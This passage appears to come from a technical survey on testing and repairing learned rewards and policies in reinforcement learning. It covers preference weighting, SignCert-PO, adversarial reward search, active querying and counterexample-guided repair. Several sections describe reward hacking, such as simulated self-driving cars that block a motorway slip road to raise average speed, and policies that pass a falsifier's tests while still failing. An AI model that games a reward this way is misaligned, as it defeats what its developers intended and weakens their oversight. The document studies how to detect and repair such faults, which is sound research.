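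A small example shows how the conclusion can fail while all the theorem's conditions hold. The conditions require only that the safety weight exceeds the ordinary weight and that both are above 0.5. Suppose they are 0.95 and 0.75. In every ordinary pair, the better clip covers one more tile of track. In every safety pair, the two clips cover the same distance, but one has a single step on the grass. A model that fits these labels exactly assigns a reward of ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, to each tile and −ln(0.95/0.05), or −2.94, to each step on the grass. Cutting a corner that gains three tiles with one step on the grass then scores 3.30 − 2.94 = 0.36, so the car cuts the corner. With a safety weight of 1, the penalty would keep growing throughout training, and the outcome would depend on when the developers stopped.

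The theorem is about the training loss, although it is worded as a claim about the reward model and the paper uses it mainly to explain the policy. Refuting the broad reading requires a reward model trained on correct answers with the required weights, and a plan that this model scores above a safer plan.

The experiments are better evidence than the proof. After 500 answers, the car that learned from safety judgments drove more slowly and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars that learned from plain preferences, over ten trials each. Safety judgments took only slightly longer to give than plain preferences (7.9 seconds per answer against 7.4). A second person's answers produced a car that never touched the grass.

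But a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, is nearly a counterexample. Kazantzidis and colleagues compared weighting all reasons equally with weighting safety above everything else. Favouring safety reduced collisions with cars, but the car drove on the grass and hit potholes more often. They suggest that ordinary preferences had been helping, since people disliked clips in which the car headed towards a distant obstacle, even when both clips were technically safe.

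The method also depends on correct safety judgments. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car still stayed almost entirely off the grass. When they corrupted answers about unsafe clips, the method still worked with up to 10% errors but failed beyond 15%. Two people who answered the same questions disagreed on only about 2% of them, excluding any that either person skipped, but grass is easier to recognise than most harms.

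### How small a change reverses a training signal

A falsifier can also look for the smallest change to the learned reward that makes a safety claim false. Ono and colleagues apply this to single training steps.

Many current algorithms have the language model write a group of perhaps eight responses to each prompt. The reward model scores them, and the advantage of a response is its score minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If errors in the reward model's scores give a response a positive advantage when it should be negative, training makes that response more likely.

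The last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum w·h, where h is the list of numbers that the rest of the network produces for a response. If h̄ is the group's average, the advantage of response j is w·(hⱼ − h̄). The most efficient way to bring this to zero is to move w directly against hⱼ − h̄, so the smallest change in w that reverses the sign is just over

Δⱼ = |advantage of j| / (length of hⱼ − h̄)

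For example, let w = (1, 0.5) and take three responses with invented values of h. Their average is (1, 1).

| Response | h | Advantage | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| B | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| C | (1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A and C have the same advantage, so ordinary training treats them alike, although changing w to (0.75, 0.75) would cancel A's advantage but not C's.

The training method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ. With ε = 0.4, the factors are about −0.13 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. Because A's factor is negative, training now pushes slightly against A. In practice, the researchers set ε so that a chosen share of the responses in each batch has a negative factor. This share was 40% in one set of experiments.

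The test used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model, and later evaluates the trained policy. The table gives the percentage of the policy's responses that the gold model scored above a human-written one. The columns show the policy before reinforcement learning and after ordinary training, training with an ensemble of three reward models, BSPO (which changes how the reward model is trained), AdvPO and SignCert-PO.

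| Task and model size | Before | Ordinary | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

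On the instruction task, ordinary training made both models worse, a failure the error-regret theorem allows for. SignCert-PO avoided this failure, and its gains were largest where the reward model was small or had little data. With the second model in the table, SignCert-PO did no better than ordinary training and clearly worse than BSPO. The researchers tuned every method using the gold model's evaluations, which a developer without access to the true reward couldn't do.

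The formula for Δ is exact, but only for changes to the last layer. When Ono and colleagues randomly changed all the parameters, responses with a larger Δ kept their sign more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72. They also note that the method targets wrong signs, but a large error in one score can shift the group's average and reverse the signs of the others. The theory does not guarantee a good final policy. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was very small, quality collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO.

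The calculation is weak as a falsification test because, like any pure distance limit, it doesn't check whether the alternative reward model fits the comparisons that people made. The changed weights (0.75, 0.75) are near the learned ones, but nobody has checked them against that data. A reward model that flips the sign of A might contradict half of it. AdvPO uses the comparison data to shape its set of alternatives, but developers who download someone else's reward model often don't have access to that data.

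### Searching for responses on which two rewards disagree

Adversarial training of reward models, a method from 2025, starts with two fixed reward models and searches for a response that one rates highly and the other rates badly. SignCert-PO instead keeps the responses fixed and measures how far the reward model would have to move. In adversarial training, another language model usually does the search and is rewarded for widening the disagreement. Developers then retrain the reward model using the responses it finds as examples of bad output.

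If both reward models learned from the same comparisons and fit them about equally well, both belong to the plausible set, and either could falsify a safety claim about a policy trained on the other. The search supplies the situation in which the claim would fail. It is also well suited to the rare styles behind the error-regret theorem, such as answers full of cat emojis, because the two models are likely to differ where there are no comparisons to constrain them.

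A disagreement between the models doesn't show which one is right, so a person has to check the response, or at least a sample of such responses. The method assumes that a response is bad if the second model rates it badly, and in Breakout a similar inference would have wrongly judged the best player to be bad. The search also misses mistakes that both models make, and two networks with the same architecture and training data will share some. A second model with a different architecture, or one that learned from different people, should share fewer, but its reward may no longer fit the original answers, which would make its disagreement weaker evidence.

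## What to do once a falsifying reward is found

A counterexample shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the fault. The policy may be unsafe, the plausible set may be too wide and include a falsifying reward that nobody holds, the simulator may have computed the wrong behaviour, or the claim may forbid something that people don't mind. Each fault needs a different repair. If the policy is unsafe, a developer who narrows the plausible set to remove the counterexample hides the failure without fixing it.

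| Possible fault | Test | Result that points to this fault |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator is wrong | Drive the tested policy and its rival on a track and measure the features | With the measured values, the loss is within the limit |
| The plausible set is too wide | Ask the person to compare two behaviours that the learned and falsifying rewards rank in opposite orders | The answer contradicts the falsifying reward |
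| The claim is badly stated | Show the behaviour to people who do hold such preferences | They find it acceptable |
| The policy is unsafe | Run all the tests above | The counterexample survives them |

It makes sense to check the simulator before asking for anyone's opinion, because an opinion of a simulated trip is of little use if the real car drives differently. In the two-weight example, the simulator gave the tested policy a closeness of 4. An error of 0.25 in that measurement could account for the whole counterexample, because if the true figure were 3.75 or less, the loss against the cautious rival would stay within 0.5 for every plausible weight.

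Developers should be slow to decide that the claim is at fault. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.7 would make the two-weight claim true without improving anyone's trip, so they should change the limit only for a reason they could have given before the search. But some claims are badly written. In *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta require that a spacecraft less than 5 m above the ground never has a tilt below −0.5. To search for violations, they add two margins, height − 5 and tilt + 0.5, and treat a negative sum as a violation. A craft at 1 m with a permitted tilt of −0.3 gets −4 + 0.2 = −3.8, which wrongly counts as a violation. They mention normalising the variables, but if the height runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, the sum is still −0.2. Taking the larger of the two margins would solve the problem, because it is negative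 only if the craft is below 5 m and its tilt is below −0.5.

If the person is an agent, such as a driver in the next lane, developers learn more from watching people in the same situation than from asking about their preferences. They could put 30 drivers in a driving simulator and see whether any speed up as the falsifying reward predicts. Even if none do, up to about one driver in ten might still speed up, by the same arithmetic as for clean random draws, so the simulator result would not be enough to dismiss a counterexample to a claim about collisions.

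### A second question for the passenger

Suppose the track test confirms the simulator's figures, so the falsifying reward at w1 = 0.35 stands. The passenger's one answer left w1 anywhere between 1/3 and 1. The developers now ask her to compare a fast trip, with a progress of 7 and a closeness of 3, with a slow one, with a progress of 4 and a closeness of 1. She prefers the fast trip if

7·w1 − 3·(1 − w1) > 4·w1 − 1·(1 − w1)

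which simplifies to 5·w1 > 2, so w1 is greater than 0.4.

If she prefers the fast trip, the loss, 3 − 7·w1, stays below 0.2 throughout the new plausible set, so the claim now holds against this rival. The old set was too wide, and the developers can keep the policy.

If she prefers the slow trip, w1 lies between 1/3 and 0.4, and the loss is between 0.2 and about 0.667. The claim could still be true, because the loss is at most 0.5 when w1 is at least 5/14. But the cautious policy is better at every value in that range, so the developers should switch to it without finding her exact weight.

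This question works because its threshold lies between 5/14 (about 0.357) and 3/7 (about 0.429). If the threshold is at least 5/14, a preference for the fast trip restores the claim. If it is at most 3/7, where the two policies tie, a preference for the slow trip means that the cautious policy is better. Any question with a threshold in this range therefore settles the matter in one answer. A question with a threshold of 0.6 might not, because a preference for the slow trip would leave the claim false without showing which policy suits her.

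One answer is conclusive only if she makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that her answers follow the Bradley-Terry rule and that all weights from 0 to 1 were equally probable at the start. With her reward multiplied by a reliability of c = 10, a preference for the fast trip lowers the probability of a loss above 0.5 from 5.6% to about 0.2%. With c = 1, the probability falls only from 23% to about 10%, and the developers would have to ask more questions. They would also have to ask more people if the car serves more than one passenger, since her answers don't rule out anyone else's preferences.

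### Letting the robot choose the question

Nobody can find a well-placed threshold by hand when there are dozens of weights. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives an early method for automating the choice. The robot samples reward functions that fit the demonstrations so far and adopts the policy that is best under the most probable one. It calculates that policy's value at risk in each state and asks the person what to do in the state where the value at risk is highest. It then adds the answer to the evidence and repeats these steps until the highest value at risk falls below a chosen limit ε.

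Under an older method, the robot asked about the states where it was least sure what to do. In one small grid world, its second question was about a state beside a blue cell, but it couldn't avoid blue from there, so the answer was useless. The risk-aware robot asked about a state beside a yellow cell instead. In another grid world with few informative states, random questions needed 3.45 times more demonstrations than risk-aware ones to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. A rival method, in which people mark the good and bad parts of a trajectory, yielded more information per question but took 866 seconds per round, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware method.

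The limit ε can also be a percentage of the best possible return, which is easier to interpret than a raw loss. But the stopping rule depends on an assumption about how reliable people are, so if the robot overestimates the reliability of a careless demonstrator, it will stop asking too soon. The method also needs the best policy for every sampled reward, a step that Bayesian REX removed a year later. More recent methods often don't use a probability distribution over rewards.

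Brown and colleagues ask about situations that the robot already has in its model. In the same year, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, went further and invented behaviour to show people before the robot is deployed. Their system, ReQueST, first learns from recorded runs how the world responds to actions. It then searches for four kinds of imaginary trajectory:

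- ones on which several reward models disagree, because a label there is likely to change the models;
- ones with a very high predicted reward, which may expose behaviour that the model overrates;
- ones with a very low predicted reward, which add examples of danger;
- ones unlike anything in the existing data.

A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and ReQueST retrains the reward models on these labels. Its search for behaviour that the reward models overrate comes close to falsification, because the user's label can show that a high predicted reward is wrong.

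In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started from the corner near the goal in training and from the opposite corner in testing, with the trap in between. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods, which could get feedback only on behaviour that occurred in training, recognised no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The task favoured ReQueST, because Reddy and colleagues designed it so that an agent would rarely reach the trap in ordinary training. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse.

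All the users were simulated, and real people may not understand an imaginary trajectory. A setting λ controls how strongly the search favours realistic behaviour. Ignoring realism gave the best results in the navigation task, but in a car-racing game the best results came from allowing only trajectories that were possible under the learned model. Reddy and colleagues point out that unrealistic driving can be hard for a user to label. In 2026, Kazantzidis and colleagues tested a similar idea with real people, using clips from a learned racing simulator.

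### Asking for a whole reward function

Engineers who write a reward function by hand usually try it in a few situations, find one where it fails, and revise it. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the robot look for those situations. It treats the engineer's reward w̃ as evidence about the true reward w*, but only in the environments that the engineer has examined. The assumption is that

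P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in those environments)

where β measures how good the engineer is at the task. A reward that works on empty roads therefore says little about crowded ones, because many different true rewards would have led the engineer to write it. The robot proposes the environment that it expects to reduce its uncertainty about w* the most, the engineer writes a reward that works there, and the process repeats.

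He and Dragan tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts designed rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles. Over four rounds, they worked with environments that the robot proposed, environments that a formula rated as difficult, or random environments. He and Dragan scored the 36 resulting reward designs by counting violations of seven rules, such as those against colliding, leaving the track and stopping. In new environments, the rewards designed with the robot's proposals led to the fewest violations on average.

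A safety claim based on the count of violations can also overlook bad driving. Several of the scenes that the experts rated most highly as edge cases broke none of the seven rules, though in some the car narrowly missed another vehicle. A falsifier that looked only for broken rules would have passed these scenes, even though the experts could see that the driving was bad. Difficult scenes were often less useful than they looked, because the rewards already handled dense traffic, while a road with only two other cars exposed a crash.

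The study is small, and the other cars held their speed, so its results don't cover drivers who react. The study also leaves the hard part, rewriting the reward, to the engineer.

### Repairing a reward from comparisons

A newer method replaces the rewriting with comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with a flawed reward that someone has written and trains a neural network g to correct it:

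repaired reward = original reward + g

Each round trains a policy on the current reward, and a person then chooses between its runs and those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. These choices are the data for fitting g. In one test problem, the original reward for a fleet of self-driving cars on a motorway is the average speed of traffic. The cars score highly by blocking the slip road so that nobody else can join, a fault that a person can see directly by comparing these runs with ordinary driving.

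A comparison between two runs doesn't determine how to correct the reward. Suppose the original reward gives blocking 10 points and ordinary driving 7, but the person prefers ordinary driving. The network could add more than 3 points to ordinary driving or take more than 3 from blocking. Adding points would also reward any mistakes in the reference policy, so the method penalises corrections to the preferred run, which favours taking points from the other one. Where the original reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method penalises corrections to both runs.

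This design suits an optimistic reward, meaning one that never scores anything below its true value. The method does not require the reward to be optimistic, though, because the penalties shrink as the repaired reward produces more pairs that the original ranks correctly. In a simulated diabetes problem, the original reward was too pessimistic about policies that were good for the patient, because it counted the cost of treatment against them. The method still did better than all the alternatives.

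Across four problems, the repair method matched or beat methods that learned a reward from scratch or repaired one differently. After two repairs, it did much better than the alternatives in three problems and matched the best alternative in the traffic problem. It also worked with an untrained reference policy. But a program supplied all the preferences, between 361 and 6,241 per round. No developer would ask an expert 6,241 questions about pandemic lockdowns, and the expert's answers would contain mistakes that the Bradley-Terry rule doesn't describe.

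Once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is provably at least as good as the reference policy, assuming the answers are noiseless and cover every comparison between possible runs of the two policies. This guarantee is weak when the reference policy is poor, and it differs from a guarantee that the loss is at most ε.

### Repairing the policy itself

Sometimes the reward is right and the policy fails only in rare situations. Retraining from scratch takes a lot of computation and may introduce new faults, so Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021) change the policy only near its failures. They search for failing runs, find the state in each where the violation begins, and train a small second policy to act correctly from just before that point. They then adjust the original policy towards the second one, using a training rule that limits the size of each change.

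Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta considered letting the second policy take over whenever danger was near, as a shield does. They rejected this because the original policy would never learn a better route around the danger, and because industrial users dislike abrupt changes to a working system. They reported that the repaired policies were safer and earned about the same reward. *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey, later extended the method to several agents acting together.

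Repairing one failure can bring back another. In *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, Boetius and Leue (2024) therefore keep every counterexample and require the policy to handle all of them after each repair. Simulating a whole run for every small change would be slow, so they train a second network, the safety critic, to predict the smallest safety margin that a run from a given state will reach. The policy could shift to behaviour that the critic wrongly rates as safe, so they also repair the critic by requiring it to give known failures a negative value.

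The policy can still return to its original behaviour if the critic forgets the original policy's failures while learning about new ones. To prevent this, Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old failing runs in the critic's training data, though their paper contains no experiments. They prove that the policy is safe if the repair loop ends and a complete verifier has done the searching. However, the loop may never end, and there is no such guarantee with a falsifier.

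More recent work also accumulates failures but uses them differently. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), each failed case can become a new rule for an AI agent, a permanent test, or both. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) repairs a robot's policy by training it on the original demonstrations mixed with selected cases in which irrelevant changes to its observations disturb its actions. The task is the same, so the demonstrator's original action is still correct and nobody has to label the new cases. This method can't repair a failure that comes from a falsifying reward in the judge's role, because there the person wants something different and the original action may itself be wrong.

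### Overfitting to the falsifier

A policy can pass every test that its developers used for repair and still be unsafe. Suppose the developers test the two-weight car at twenty evenly spaced values of w1, the lowest of which is 0.35. They find the failure there and adjust the policy until its closeness falls from 4 to 3.9, with the same progress of 10. Its loss against the cautious policy is now

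(7·w1 − 1) − (13.9·w1 − 3.9) = 2.9 − 6.9·w1

At w1 = 0.35 the loss is 0.485, within the limit, and the other nineteen tests also pass. But at w1 = 0.34 the loss is 0.554, over the limit, so the developers have moved the failures to values of w1 that their falsifier doesn't test.

Real systems can also pass one check and fail another. The shielded navigation policies of Le and colleagues, for example, satisfied the model checker but failed under a different search. The repaired reward in the diabetes problem had a related weakness. Policies did well on it when trained for as long as they were during the repair, but eventually got worse with longer training. The comparisons had corrected the faults that shorter training exposed, and longer training apparently exposed others. In the traffic and pandemic problems, longer training did no harm.

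Training only on failures can also damage abilities a model already had. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a language model to produce counterexamples to false theorems. Training it only to imitate counterexamples cut the share of true theorems it recognised from 27% to zero. When the model was asked directly whether a theorem was true, the share fell from 36% to 21%, and the model called 70% of true theorems false. A car that learned only from near-collisions could similarly come to treat ordinary traffic as dangerous. Mixing in ordinary demonstrations, as *It's Not Just More Demos* does, is a sensible precaution.

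A larger and more varied set of counterexamples also helps, because a narrow rule is less likely to fit all of them by accident. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), language models inferring a text pattern from examples succeeded more often when the researchers grouped the counterexamples to cover the region of error systematically. In the driving example, this means testing several weights around 0.35, and several traffic situations, before deciding on a repair.

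The developers still need a test that they have kept out of the repair. They should hold back a second falsifier that searches differently, along with comparisons that nobody used to fit the reward or narrow the plausible set. In the two-weight case, a search that started at w1 = 0.35 and moved in whichever direction the loss rose would soon find the remaining failures, which begin just below 0.348. If the passenger's answers to the held-back comparisons contradict the repaired reward, the developers have narrowed the set around the wrong preferences, which no search inside that set could reveal.

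The held-back test may miss the same problems as the first one. Two falsifiers that use the same simulator will miss the same errors in it, and new answers about the same features can't reveal a feature that everyone forgot. So the final test should differ in more than its search algorithm, for instance by using people who took no part in the earlier comparisons and some trips on a real track. If the policy fails and the developers use that failure to repair it, the held-back falsifier becomes part of training, and the next version needs a new one.
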